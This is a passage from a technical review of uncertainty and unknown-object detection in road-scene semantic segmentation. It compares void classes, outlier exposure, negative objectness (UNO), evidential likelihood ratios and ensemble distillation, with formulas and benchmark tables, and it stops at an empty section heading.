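In Cityscapes, void covers several unrelated things. It includes movable objects such as bins, prams and animals, fixed objects without a class of their own, and patches too distant or too hidden to identify. It also includes the recording car's bonnet, which fills the bottom of the frame, and the narrow borders that remain after software corrects the image geometry. Eight named classes, including caravan, trailer, bridge and tunnel, don't count in the scoring either, and most training code adds them to void. CamVid has 32 labels,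 including void. Most researchers merge the others into 11 classes and treat whatever doesn't fit as void.

Since training and scoring normally skip void pixels, a network can label the bonnet "car" or "road" without affecting its mIoU. Blum and colleagues also leave the original void pixels out of their main test of unknown objects, because some may be borderline cases.

### Adding class K + 1

A network with K named classes gets one more output, and the softmax runs over K + 1 logits. Void pixels now count in training, with void as their true class. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy:

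ℓ = −log p(y), where y = K + 1 for a void pixel.

The uncertainty score is the probability of the extra class:

s = p(K+1) = exp z(K+1) / Σ exp z(k), summed over k from 1 to K + 1.

Unlike ordinary softmax confidence, this score depends on the overall level of the named logits. Adding ten to each of them pushes the void score towards zero, because the void logit stays where it was. If E is the energy of the K named logits, the score can also be written as

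s = 1 / (1 + exp(−E − z(K+1))),

so it rises with the energy and with the void logit. Training now has a reason to keep the named logits low on unfamiliar pixels, at least on those that resemble the void examples.

The table shows four invented pixels in a network with three named classes (truck, bus and road) and a void class.

| Pixel | Truck, bus and road logits | Void logit | Highest named probability | Void score |
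|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a truck | (8, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| Vehicle that could be a truck or a bus | (5, 5, 0) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Unknown object unlike any named class | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Unknown object that resembles a truck | (5, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

The same void pixels can also train a network without an extra class. Entropy maximisation replaces the loss on those pixels with

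ℓ_void = −(1/K) Σ log p(c), summed over the K named classes.

This loss is lowest when all K classes get the same probability, which is also when the entropy is highest. With 19 classes, the minimum loss and the maximum entropy are both log 19, or about 2.94. The uncertainty score is the softmax entropy, as in an ordinary network.

With entropy maximisation, a pixel on the edge of a car and a pixel on an unknown object should both get high entropy, so entropy alone does not distinguish them. A void class separates them by giving unknown objects their own label. When Blum and colleagues trained both versions on the void pixels of Cityscapes, the void class detected unknown objects better on all four test sets, but it lowered mIoU by ten points, compared with about one for entropy maximisation.

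### Why void pixels make poor training data

Void pixels are a narrow sample of the unknown, because they come from the same streets and camera as the named classes. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) took a strong network already trained on Cityscapes and trained it further for high entropy on void pixels. It became better at detecting unlabelled objects in unseen Cityscapes images, but its AP on the road obstacles of LostAndFound fell from 46 to 17. Entropy had risen on the obstacles, but also on many ordinary pixels, which vastly outnumber obstacle pixels. This network had no extra class, which suggests that the void pixels themselves caused the drop.

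The void class is also very varied. It covers bins, bridges and distant pixels that nobody could identify, and the last layer has a single set of weights for all of them. If that layer works like a comparison with one template per class, a template suits cars much better than such a mixture. Some void pixels also look almost the same as pixels from named classes. A trailer looks like a truck and a guard rail looks like a fence, so the network has to learn to separate features that hardly differ.

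The network can reduce much of the void loss without learning anything about unknown objects. The bonnet has nearly the same shape and position in every frame from a given car, and the borders are always at the edge of the image, so the network can label both using features that encode position. For the remaining void pixels, it can learn what clutter looks like in the training cities. Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms from the void class in LostAndFound scenes, which show housing estates, industrial areas and large car parks that look unlike the streets in Cityscapes.

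Even a good void class can miss an unknown object, because its softmax score also depends on the logits of the named classes. The two unknown objects in the table have the same void logit, but the second also has a truck logit of 5, which lowers its void score from 0.87 to 0.12. A driving system might meet such an object, for example one that looks like a truck from behind. The road class can also outscore void. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) points out that road pixels make up a large part of the training data, so networks tend to label unknown objects on the road as "road" with high confidence.

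The network can also mistake known objects for void. During training, every void pixel that resembles a truck pushes the truck logit down, so the network then labels some real trucks as void. This may explain part of the ten-point loss in mIoU. Zhang and colleagues advise against an extra class when engineers retrain only the final layer, because grouping such diverse objects into one class can harm the recognition of known ones.

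### Why the void score cannot find ordinary errors

Error detection covers only pixels of the named classes, so a prediction of void is always wrong there, and the void score flags an error that the void class itself caused. Blum and colleagues therefore call the void class's results on this task meaningless and report no figures for them.

Choosing the label from the named classes only and reading the void probability separately removes the circularity. The void score is then well defined, but it carries little information about ordinary errors. The truck-or-bus pixel in the table has a void score of only 0.01, although the two labels are about equally likely. Training does not teach the network to raise the void score for such a tie, because both candidates are named classes.

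Entropy maximisation on the same void pixels does not have this defect. In Blum and colleagues' test of error detection on foggy and unfamiliar scenes, it reached an AP of 71.3, against 68.4 for the entropy of the ordinary network. Some of that gain comes from having more errors to find, since its mIoU on those scenes was about ten points lower than the ordinary network's.

### Negatives from outside the road

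Most later work still trains on negatives (examples that belong to none of the named classes) but takes them from other datasets, a technique known as outlier exposure. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection* (2018) trained a separate detector to distinguish road images from those in ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection. Ambiguity between a truck and a bus doesn't affect this detector, because both count as road-scene content.

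The same group then merged the detector with the segmentation network. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, put two output heads on shared features. One head gives probabilities for the K named classes, and the other gives the probability that the pixel is an outlier. Each has its own cross-entropy loss:

- Segmentation: −log p(y), summed over known pixels only.
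- Outlier detection: −log p(o), summed over all pixels, where o is "known" or "outlier".

Negatives never enter the segmentation loss, so the named classes don't compete with an extra one. When the outlier probability exceeds a threshold, an outlier label replaces the predicted class.

The negatives came from 544,546 ImageNet photographs, with one object cropped from each. Some of these crops show cabs and streetcars, or have buildings and trees in the background, and so carry the wrong label. Bevandić and colleagues dealt with this by filling each training batch with roughly equal numbers of road images and negative images, so that correctly labeled cars far outnumber mislabeled ones.

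Their early detectors were trained on images that were either entirely familiar or entirely foreign. They worked well on such images but poorly on mixtures, which are the case that matters on a road. Pasting shrunken negatives into road scenes solved this problem, and patches of widely varying size worked best. The group left out void pixels so that it could use the same negatives with every dataset.

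On the real obstacles of the Fishyscapes benchmark, this method reached an average precision of 30.9, three times that of the void class. Small obstacles remained difficult, and Bevandić and colleagues got their best results on them by combining the outlier head with maximum softmax probability.

#### High entropy on COCO objects

Chan and colleagues kept entropy maximisation and replaced the void pixels with images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They removed every image that contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which left 46,751. Training then minimised a weighted sum:

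L = (1 − λ) × average of −log p(y) on Cityscapes + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(c) on COCO

With λ at 0.9, four rounds of further training were enough. Each round used all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random images from COCO, so training used at most 1,188 different COCO images.

On LostAndFound, AP rose from 46 to 76 and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. On a Fishyscapes validation set of only 30 images, AP rose from 28 to 81. The mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 90% to 89%. A weaker network improved less on LostAndFound, where its AP rose from 36 to 51, and its mIoU fell further, from 80% to 76%. In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues improved a DINOv2 network with the same kind of entropy training, using pasted objects.

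High entropy still flags many harmless regions, so Chan and colleagues added a logistic regression to filter them out. It uses 83 simple measurements of each flagged region, such as its size and average entropy, to predict whether the region touches a real obstacle. Together, the training and the filter reduced the total number of false alarms and missed obstacles on LostAndFound to 598, from 1,242 for the original network at its best threshold.

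Most of that reduction comes from the filter, which cuts the errors to 714 even when applied to the original network. The filter was also trained on other flagged regions of LostAndFound, an advantage it would not have with entirely new kinds of obstacle.

### The void class returns as "negative objectness"

With better negatives, the extra class became competitive again. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, call its probability negative objectness and combine it with softmax confidence. Their score, UNO, is a simple sum:

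s = p(K+1) − max p(c), with the maximum over the K named classes.

The two terms detect different kinds of unknown objects. An object similar to the training negatives gets a high void probability. An object that resembles neither the negatives nor any named class may get a low void probability, but the network often spreads the remaining probability over several named classes, which the second term detects.

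The sum doesn't solve the problem of unknown objects that resemble known classes. For the four pixels in the table above, the scores are −1.00, −0.48, 0.83 and −0.75, so the unknown object that looks like a truck still ranks below an ordinary tie between truck and bus. In the example images of Delić and colleagues, the uncertainty term causes false alarms at class borders, and negative objectness flags some known objects. The sum suppresses many of both errors because the two terms are seldom wrong in the same place.

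Part of UNO's success comes from its underlying network, Mask2Former, which first divides the image into regions, called masks, and then classifies each region as a whole. Mask2Former already has a "no object" output for masks that match nothing, so the negative class becomes class K + 2. A pixel's score is the sum of all mask scores, each weighted by how strongly that mask covers the pixel.

*On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation* (Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, 2023) found that mask-level predictions help greatly even without further training. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because the network's internal object queries behave like separate tests of one class against everything else. The network can then reject every known class for an unknown region instead of having to assign the region to one of them.

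On the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, UNO reached an AP of 96.3 for unusual objects anywhere in the scene and 93.2 for small obstacles on the road, compared with 36.6 and 10.4 for the older void class. Further training took 30 minutes on three graphics cards. UNO's mIoU on Cityscapes was 83.7%, so adding a void class need not reduce segmentation quality as the older one did.

Delić and colleagues also tested each term alone, once with real objects from the ADE20K dataset as negatives and once with patches from a generative model trained alongside the network. The table gives AP on three validation sets.

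| Negatives | Score | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Fishyscapes Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | Negative objectness | 69.0 | 92.6 | 80.4 |
| Real objects | Uncertainty | 74.1 | 72.1 | 66.2 |
| Real objects | UNO (sum) | 81.8 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| Generated patches | Negative objectness | 26.6 | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| Generated patches | Uncertainty | 71.9 | 95.7 | 70.4 |
| Generated patches | UNO (sum) | 74.5 | 96.9 | 82.4 |

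Negative objectness is another name for the void score, and its performance depends heavily on the negatives used in training. When these are generated patches, its score falls to 26.6 on the real obstacles of Lost & Found, while that of the uncertainty term barely changes. Adding the two terms still beats using uncertainty alone, by two to three points on Lost & Found and by twelve on RoadAnomaly.

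### Does the network learn the unknown or the negatives?

A network trained with outlier exposure may learn to recognise the objects in its negative set rather than the unknown in general. Blum and colleagues see this as a problem for any benchmark with public data. If a method can use training images A and known outliers B, testing it on B cannot show whether it recognises everything outside A or has only learned to tell A from B. They therefore keep their main test sets hidden and regularly add new objects from the web. Using separate datasets for training and testing helps only partly, because similar objects can appear in both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their test data contain dogs, which share visual features with the cats in COCO.

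Delić and colleagues tested the objection by using a single category, sea, as negatives and then pasting either patches of sea or chairs into 100 Cityscapes images.

| Training | Score | AP on sea | AP on chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives | Uncertainty | 16.2 | 11.9 |
| Sea as negatives | Uncertainty | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| Sea as negatives | Negative objectness | 95.4 | 76.2 |
| Sea as negatives | UNO (sum) | 96.7 | 82.3 |

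Negative objectness scores 19 points lower on chairs than on sea, which is the bias the objection predicts. But its score on chairs, 76.2, is still far above the 11.9 of the network without negatives, so some of what it learned from training on sea carries over to chairs.

The network may partly be recognizing the look of a pasted patch, since the sea and the chairs were added to the images in the same way. Another test by Delić and colleagues supports this explanation. They pasted in crops of ordinary road scenes as negatives, which contain nothing unknown. UNO reached an AP of 86.5 on RoadAnomaly, almost as high as the 88.5 with real objects. On the real obstacles of Lost & Found, however, its FPR95 was 62.5%, against 1.3% with real objects as negatives. Learning to notice misplaced patches evidently helps on some tests, but it does not replace training with varied negatives.

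Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in the style of the pasted objects. COCO photographs differ from Cityscapes images in colour and texture, so a network can identify the negatives by style alone, which won't help it detect a real object filmed by the car's own camera. They used a generative model to give COCO objects the style of Cityscapes before pasting them in. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this raised AP by 15.6 to 21.3 points, depending on the formula for the score. The objects were the same, so much of the weakness had come from their style rather than the choice of objects.

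### Allowing for imperfect negatives

Work in 2025 began to treat the negatives as a biased sample from the start. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) leaves the image network unchanged and trains a small classifier on its features to estimate how much more likely a pixel's features are among the pasted COCO objects than among the known classes. When trained in the ordinary way, this classifier becomes overconfident on features unlike either group, as softmax does, and tends to mistake rare known classes for unknown objects.

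Their remedy comes from evidential learning, in which a network outputs amounts of evidence instead of probabilities. For each pixel there are two non-negative amounts, e_out for "unknown" and e_in for "known", and the score is

s = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1).

Adding one to both e_out and e_in matters most when evidence is scarce. With e_out = 0.1 and e_in = 0.01, the plain ratio is 10, but the score is 1.1 ÷ 1.01, or 1.09, which is close to undecided. With e_out = 100 and e_in = 10, the plain ratio is still 10, but the score is 9.2. The training loss also penalises evidence for the wrong answer, which discourages large amounts of evidence where training examples are rare or contradict each other.

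Across five test sets, the evidential classifier averaged 90.9 AP, compared with 87.4 for the ordinary classifier, and reduced the average FPR95 from 4.4% to 2.5%. The largest gain in AP was on LostAndFound-NoKnown, from 73.7 to 80.9. The boxes and pallets in that set differ considerably from the COCO objects used as negatives, so the method helps most where the negatives least resemble the unknown objects.

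UNO remains two to three AP points ahead of the evidential classifier on three of the four test sets they share, but is clearly worse on RoadAnomaly. A direct comparison is difficult because UNO was trained on more road images and a broader set of negatives.

Two 2026 papers continue these ideas. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* applies synthetic negatives to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* studies evidential uncertainty at the pixel level.

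Even a detector with no extra class in the softmax can miss parts of unknown objects that resemble known classes. Hölle and colleagues report that theirs misses the tyres and some trailer parts of unknown vehicles, because the same parts occur on known objects in Cityscapes.

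## Distillation: a student network that imitates a costly teacher

A void class can learn only from the unknown objects in its training data, whereas distillation needs no such examples. It trains one fast student network to imitate the outputs of a slow teacher, either MC dropout or a deep ensemble. These outputs reflect the disagreement between several predictions, which a single ordinary pass lacks. How much of this disagreement the student can learn depends on which of the teacher's outputs it copies and which images it is trained on.

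### The training loop

The teacher is either one dropout network that runs many times or an ensemble of separately trained networks. The student is a single network, often with the same architecture. Training has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on labelled images in the usual way, then fix its weights.
2. Run a training image through the teacher several times, or once through each member of the ensemble. Every pixel now has several sets of class probabilities.
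3. Turn these sets into a target, such as their average.
4. Run the image through the student and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to the target. Most versions also use the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the human labels.

Only the student runs in the car. The many passes still cost time, but engineers pay for them once, during training.

The training target limits what the student can learn. For example, a teacher made of four networks might classify two pixels that could each be road or pavement.

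| Pixel | Probability of road from each network | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |

At pixel B the networks give similar probabilities, which indicate that the image is ambiguous. At pixel A their probabilities differ, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A student that learns the mean gets the target 0.7 for both pixels, so its output cannot distinguish them.

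Showing the student each network's prediction separately doesn't help if the loss is cross-entropy. Let pₘ(c) be the probability of class c from network m, p̄(c) the average over all M networks, and q(c) the student's probability. Then

(1/M) Σₘ [−Σ pₘ(c) log q(c)] = −Σ p̄(c) log q(c).

The individual predictions enter the loss only through their average, so the student needs a different kind of output and a different loss to learn their spread.

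### Learning the mean

The standard loss for learning the mean is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p̄ ‖ q) = Σ p̄(c) log( p̄(c) / q(c) )

It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's average. The student's softmax confidence or entropy then serves as the uncertainty score.

Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018), in *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, used a variant that averages logits instead of probabilities. With z̄ for the teacher's mean logits and z for the student's, the loss for one image is

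L = ‖z − z̄‖² + λ × cross-entropy on the true label + γ × a regularisation term.

Averaging logits can make the target more confident where the networks disagree than where they agree, as the two pixels above show. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the two logits, and 0.5 to a gap of 0. The networks disagree at pixel A, where the average gap is 1.1. This gives a target probability of 0.75, which is slightly more confident than the target for pixel B.

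Gurau and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, using 100 dropout passes as the teacher. Their calibration error is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Passes | Misclassified images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 13.3% | 0.968 |
| MC dropout | 10 | 12.1% | 0.033 |
| MC dropout | 100 | 11.7% | 0.033 |
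| Student | 1 | 10.0% | 0.093 |

The student removed most of the calibration error in a single pass and classified more images correctly. The ordinary network gave 77% of its predictions a confidence above 0.95, while the student did so for only 38%. That made the student slightly underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident.

In a second test, on an object detector for everyday photographs, the calibration error fell by more than half while detection quality hardly changed. Both tests used images like those in the training set. Gurau and colleagues did not establish how the student would behave on very different images.

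### Learning the whole distribution

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* keeps the disagreement by changing what the student's logits mean. The student now describes a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter per class, computed from the logit:

α(c) = exp z(c), with α₀ = Σ α(c)

The mean probability of class c is α(c)/α₀, which is the ordinary softmax. The sum α₀ controls how tightly the sets of probabilities cluster around this mean. The probability of a class with mean π has variance π(1 − π)/(α₀ + 1).

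Softmax confidence discards the overall level of the logits, but this method uses it. The Dirichlet distribution at pixel A has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which corresponds to logits of 1.09 and 0.24. With the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.01, the logits would be 7.29 and 6.45. The mean is the same because the gap between the logits is 0.85 in both cases, but the higher level means that the teacher's networks agree.

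The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's predictions under the student's distribution:

L = −(1/M) Σₘ [ log Γ(α₀) − Σ log Γ(α(c)) + Σ (α(c) − 1) log pₘ(c) ]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. After training, closed-form formulas give the total uncertainty and the mutual information from one pass through the student. On three datasets of small photographs, these students detected misclassified and unfamiliar images better than ordinary networks and better than students trained to match only the mean prediction.

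The loss is hard to minimise. On training images, the teacher usually puts nearly all the probability on one class, while an untrained student spreads it almost equally across the classes, so the two distributions barely overlap. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* therefore starts with a high softmax temperature, which brings them closer together, and lowers it to 1 during training.

Many classes make the problem worse. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) traces this to large gradients from improbable classes. The loss contains the logarithm of each class's probability, and a probability of one in a million contributes log p = −13.8, so classes that hardly matter for the prediction can dominate training. The paper replaces the teacher's individual predictions with a single Dirichlet distribution that has the same mean and roughly the same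 spread, and trains the student to match it. This loses finer details, such as whether the teacher's networks fall into two opposing groups.

#### A Gaussian over the logits

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, applied the idea to segmentation but replaced the Dirichlet distribution. When they tried it with an ensemble as the teacher, training failed to converge. Their student instead gives a mean μ and a log variance s for each class's logit at each pixel. If zₜ is the teacher's logit in run t, the loss for that logit is

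½ exp(−s) (zₜ − μ)² + ½ s,

averaged over pixels and runs. If μ equals the mean of the teacher's logits, the loss is lowest when exp(s) equals their variance. The first term penalises a variance that is too small, and the second penalises one that is too large. The total loss adds cross-entropy on the human labels with equal weight.

Mutual information can't be computed from these Gaussians with a closed formula, so the student samples 50 sets of logits from them and applies softmax to each. This takes little time because it repeats only the network's last, trivial step.

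The table shows the results on CamVid road scenes and on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC. The teacher is a dropout network with 50 passes. The ranking error measures how far ranking the pixels by uncertainty differs from ranking them by actual error, and zero is perfect. For comparison, Shen and colleagues also trained a student on the mean alone.

| Dataset | Network | mIoU | Calibration error (thousandths) | Ranking error (hundredths) | Seconds per image |
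|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | Teacher | 64.5% | 3.78 | 1.47 | 1.6 |
| CamVid | Student of the distribution | 65.0% | 2.23 | 1.60 | 0.078 |
| CamVid | Student of the mean | 64.2% | 6.73 | 2.59 | 0.078 |
| Pascal VOC | Teacher | 69.7% | 62.7 | 4.35 | 0.51 |
| Pascal VOC | Student of the distribution | 72.7% | 59.0 | 3.82 | 0.028 |
| Pascal VOC | Student of the mean | 69.1% | 67.5 | 4.86 | 0.028 |

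The student trained on the teacher's distribution runs about 20 times faster than the teacher and beats it on every measure except ranking error on CamVid. The student trained on the mean is worse than the teacher on every measure of quality. This supports the argument from pixels A and B, although the two students also had different losses, which may explain some of the difference.

Shen and colleagues also tested the networks on unknown objects by leaving pedestrians and cyclists out of the CamVid training classes. Both the teacher and the student assigned these objects higher uncertainty than networks trained on all the classes did, and the increase was larger for the student. In one ordinary CamVid image, the teacher confidently labelled part of the recording car as road, while the student assigned it high uncertainty. Shen and colleagues compared the student only with its teacher in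 this test, so the result doesn't show whether the student would beat plain softmax confidence.

### A separate output for the spread

A more direct approach is to add a second output to the student and train it to predict the teacher's standard deviation. The target would be 0.2 for pixel A and 0 for pixel B.

Holder and Shafique (2021), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation*, did this on Cityscapes. Their teacher was an ensemble of 25 copies of DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, with a small encoder suited to real-time use. To make the copies differ more, they varied the learning rate, optimiser and data augmentation. For each pixel and each of the 19 classes, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 25 probabilities.

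The student was another DeepLabv3+ that they had already trained on the human labels. They replaced its last layer with two heads, each giving 19 numbers per pixel. One predicts the class probabilities and the other the standard deviations. Three losses train them together:

L = L_dist + 0.1 L_cls + 1.1 L_unc

- L_dist is the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's mean.
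- L_cls is the cross-entropy on the human labels.
- L_unc is the mean squared difference between the student's predicted standard deviations and the teacher's.

A single DeepLabv3+ reached 67.6% mIoU, the teacher ensemble 72.3% and the student 68.1%, so the student kept only about a tenth of the ensemble's gain over the single network. It followed the teacher's uncertainty more closely, with a mean predicted uncertainty of 0.104 against the teacher's 0.111.

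Holder and Shafique compared the scores on ordinary errors by plotting their distributions over correct and wrong pixels. Very few wrong pixels had a student uncertainty below 0.05. The single network's softmax confidence was spread almost evenly over its wrong pixels, with a slight peak near 1. They concluded that softmax is a poor predictor of uncertainty. The plots suggest an advantage for the student, but Holder and Shafique give no AP, AUROC or other ranking measure for this comparison, and the two scores come from different networks.

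#### The test on unfamiliar images

They then tested whether the student could recognise whole images that differ from its training data. The familiar images were the Cityscapes validation set, on which the student reached 68.1% mIoU. The unfamiliar ones came from three sources:

- Cityscapes with synthetic fog, where mIoU was 58.9%.
- Cityscapes with synthetic rain, where mIoU was 34.8%.
- A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi with different scenes and a different look, where mIoU was 34.4%.

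To get one score per image, they averaged the predicted standard deviations over the classes at each pixel and then took the minimum, mean, median or maximum over all pixels. The median separated familiar from unfamiliar images best. The maximum uncertainty was generally *lower* for the unfamiliar images than for the familiar ones.

Holder and Shafique suggest that the student's uncertainty estimates are themselves less certain on unfamiliar images, so it rarely predicts high values. The loss provides a more concrete explanation. When a network's features carry little information about the target, it minimises squared error by predicting a value near the average target. The student learned to predict high values from particular patterns in clear Cityscapes images, such as the thin outline of a distant pole. Fog and rain blur these patterns, so its predictions move towards the average. This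 would raise the median and lower the maximum, as Holder and Shafique observed.

A formula combining several of these statistics separated the datasets better than any single statistic. It clearly distinguished the rainy images and A2D2 from Cityscapes, while the foggy images overlapped more with the clear ones. However, the formula was chosen by comparing results on the test images, which makes it look better than it would on new data.

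Holder and Shafique compared the student with softmax confidence only in the pixel plots for ordinary errors, not in the image-level test. A softmax score averaged over the image might also rise in rain, so the image-level test doesn't show that distillation is better than softmax confidence at detecting degraded images.

#### One number per pixel instead of nineteen

*DUDES* (Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method. Its student network estimates the standard deviation only for the class it predicts, since a driving system would normally ignore the other 18. The new head adds 257 parameters to the network's 12.3 million.

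The labels come from ordinary training on the human annotations, with no imitation of the teacher's mean. The second loss compares the teacher's standard deviation σ with the student's prediction u, over N pixels:

L_U = √[ (1/N) Σ (log(σ + 1) − log(u + 1))² ]

Landgraf and colleagues say that the logarithm draws attention to pixels with high uncertainty, but its effect is small and partly the reverse. The loss is slightly larger for underestimates than for overestimates. With σ = 0.2, an underestimate of 0.1 produces a difference of 0.087, and an overestimate of 0.1 produces 0.080. But the logarithm flattens as σ grows, so an error of a given size adds less to the loss where the uncertainty is high.

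The teacher was an ensemble of ten DeepLabv3+ networks. On one graphics card, the ensemble took 217.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 18.5 for the student and 18.3 for an ordinary network. The next table compares mean uncertainty by predicted class in the two studies.

| Class | Teacher, Holder and Shafique | Student, Holder and Shafique | Teacher, DUDES | Student, DUDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
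| Road | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Truck | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Train | 0.257 | 0.127 | 0.195 | 0.171 |
| Bicycle | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.150 |
| Mean of all 19 classes | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.108 |

Holder and Shafique's student underestimates the uncertainty of uncertain classes such as train and overestimates that of more certain ones such as bicycle. The DUDES student is closer to its teacher on trucks and trains, but not much closer on bicycles. Matching class averages is a weak test because it doesn't show whether the student is uncertain about the right pixels within each class.

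A better test progressively removes the most uncertain pixels and measures mIoU on the rest. The DUDES student rises from 73.8% to 89.6% when 70% of pixels are removed, while the teacher rises from 71.3% to 92.5%. The student starts ahead but ends behind, which suggests that its uncertainty identifies errors somewhat less well than the teacher's. Landgraf and colleagues did not run this test with softmax confidence, so the results don't show what the extra head adds to a score the network already produces without it.

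Distillation also explains little of the student's lead in labelling. The student started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the ensemble's members started from random weights. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet start reached 73.7%. The student reached only 64.6% when it started from random weights and trained for the same length of time.

### Why the student is too confident

These students learn from the same images as their teachers. After long training, every network in an ensemble fits those images closely, so the networks' predictions on them hardly differ. Suppose four networks give road a probability of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98 on a distant kerb in a training image. The standard deviation is 0.005, and the student learns to predict low uncertainty for similar kerbs. On a similar kerb in a new image, the four networks might give 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with a standard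 deviation of 0.2, but the student would still predict a value near 0.005.

The gap between training and test images is probably largest for objects that the networks memorised without learning them well, such as a rare vehicle that appears in three training images. The student would then be overconfident where the teacher's disagreement is most useful. A lower threshold would solve the problem if the student underestimated the uncertainty of every pixel by the same factor, because the ranking of pixels would be unaffected, but it may not be enough if the underestimate varies between objects.

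Training the student on separate images would avoid this, but labelled road scenes are scarce. Holder and Shafique would have preferred two training sets but considered Cityscapes too small to split.

#### No targets outside the training data

A student that matches its teacher on every training image can still differ from it on other images, because the loss contains no term for them. Englesson and Azizpour (2019) tested this in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*. They distilled the mean prediction of an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, into a single network of the same size. On new CIFAR-10 images, the student's probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's. On photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the classes, the student's predictions had much lower entropy than the ensemble's, meaning the student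 was far more confident.

This student learned only the mean. It copied the mean well on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so the loss of information about disagreement is not the whole explanation.

Evidence from road scenes supports the same conclusion, though the effect is milder. Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, tested the DUDES networks without retraining on Cityscapes images with synthetic fog and rain.

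| Test images | Teacher mIoU | Student mIoU | Teacher uncertainty | Student uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71.3% | 73.8% | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Thin fog | 64.2% | 67.4% | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Medium fog | 57.6% | 60.5% | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Thick fog | 46.7% | 49.3% | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| Light rain | 47.7% | 48.3% | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| Medium rain | 40.6% | 42.2% | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Heavy rain | 34.9% | 36.1% | 0.162 | 0.140 |

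In clear weather the student matches its teacher almost exactly. Between clear weather and heavy rain, the teacher's mean uncertainty rises by 0.056 and the student's by only 0.032, while the student's mIoU falls by half. Landgraf tried to run Holder and Shafique's student on these images for comparison but could not reproduce their results, despite considerable effort.

Shen and colleagues found the opposite when they trained on CamVid and tested on Cityscapes. Both networks did poorly, but the student beat its teacher on every measure, including calibration. They suspect that learning from the teacher's softer probabilities made the student less confident in general. Cityscapes is also much closer to CamVid than house numbers are to animals, and their student had learned from altered copies of the training images. A student is therefore not always worse than its teacher on new data, but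 matching the teacher on familiar images does not guarantee that it will do as well on new ones.

#### The teacher's own blind spots

Even a perfect student would reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If all 25 networks of an ensemble label a tiger as a person with a probability of 0.98, the standard deviation is zero, and a perfect student also predicts zero. The networks share their training images, their list of classes and usually their architecture, so they can easily make the same mistake.

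On the MUAD dataset, the ensemble's FPR95 for unknown objects was only about six points lower than the single network's, so a student that imitated the ensemble perfectly would improve on the single network by only that much.

The student's uncertainty also reflects disagreement among the teacher's predictions, not the student's errors. In another experiment, on Pascal VOC, Landgraf used two teachers with different dropout rates.

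| Share of units switched off | Teacher mIoU | Student mIoU | Teacher uncertainty | Student uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.1% | 78.7% | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 65.6% | 78.4% | 0.157 | 0.135 |

The two students label the images almost equally well, but one has a mean uncertainty two thirds higher than the other. The difference comes from a setting of the teacher. An engineer therefore can't read an uncertainty value as the probability of an error and has to set the threshold separately for each student.

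### Better targets and better images

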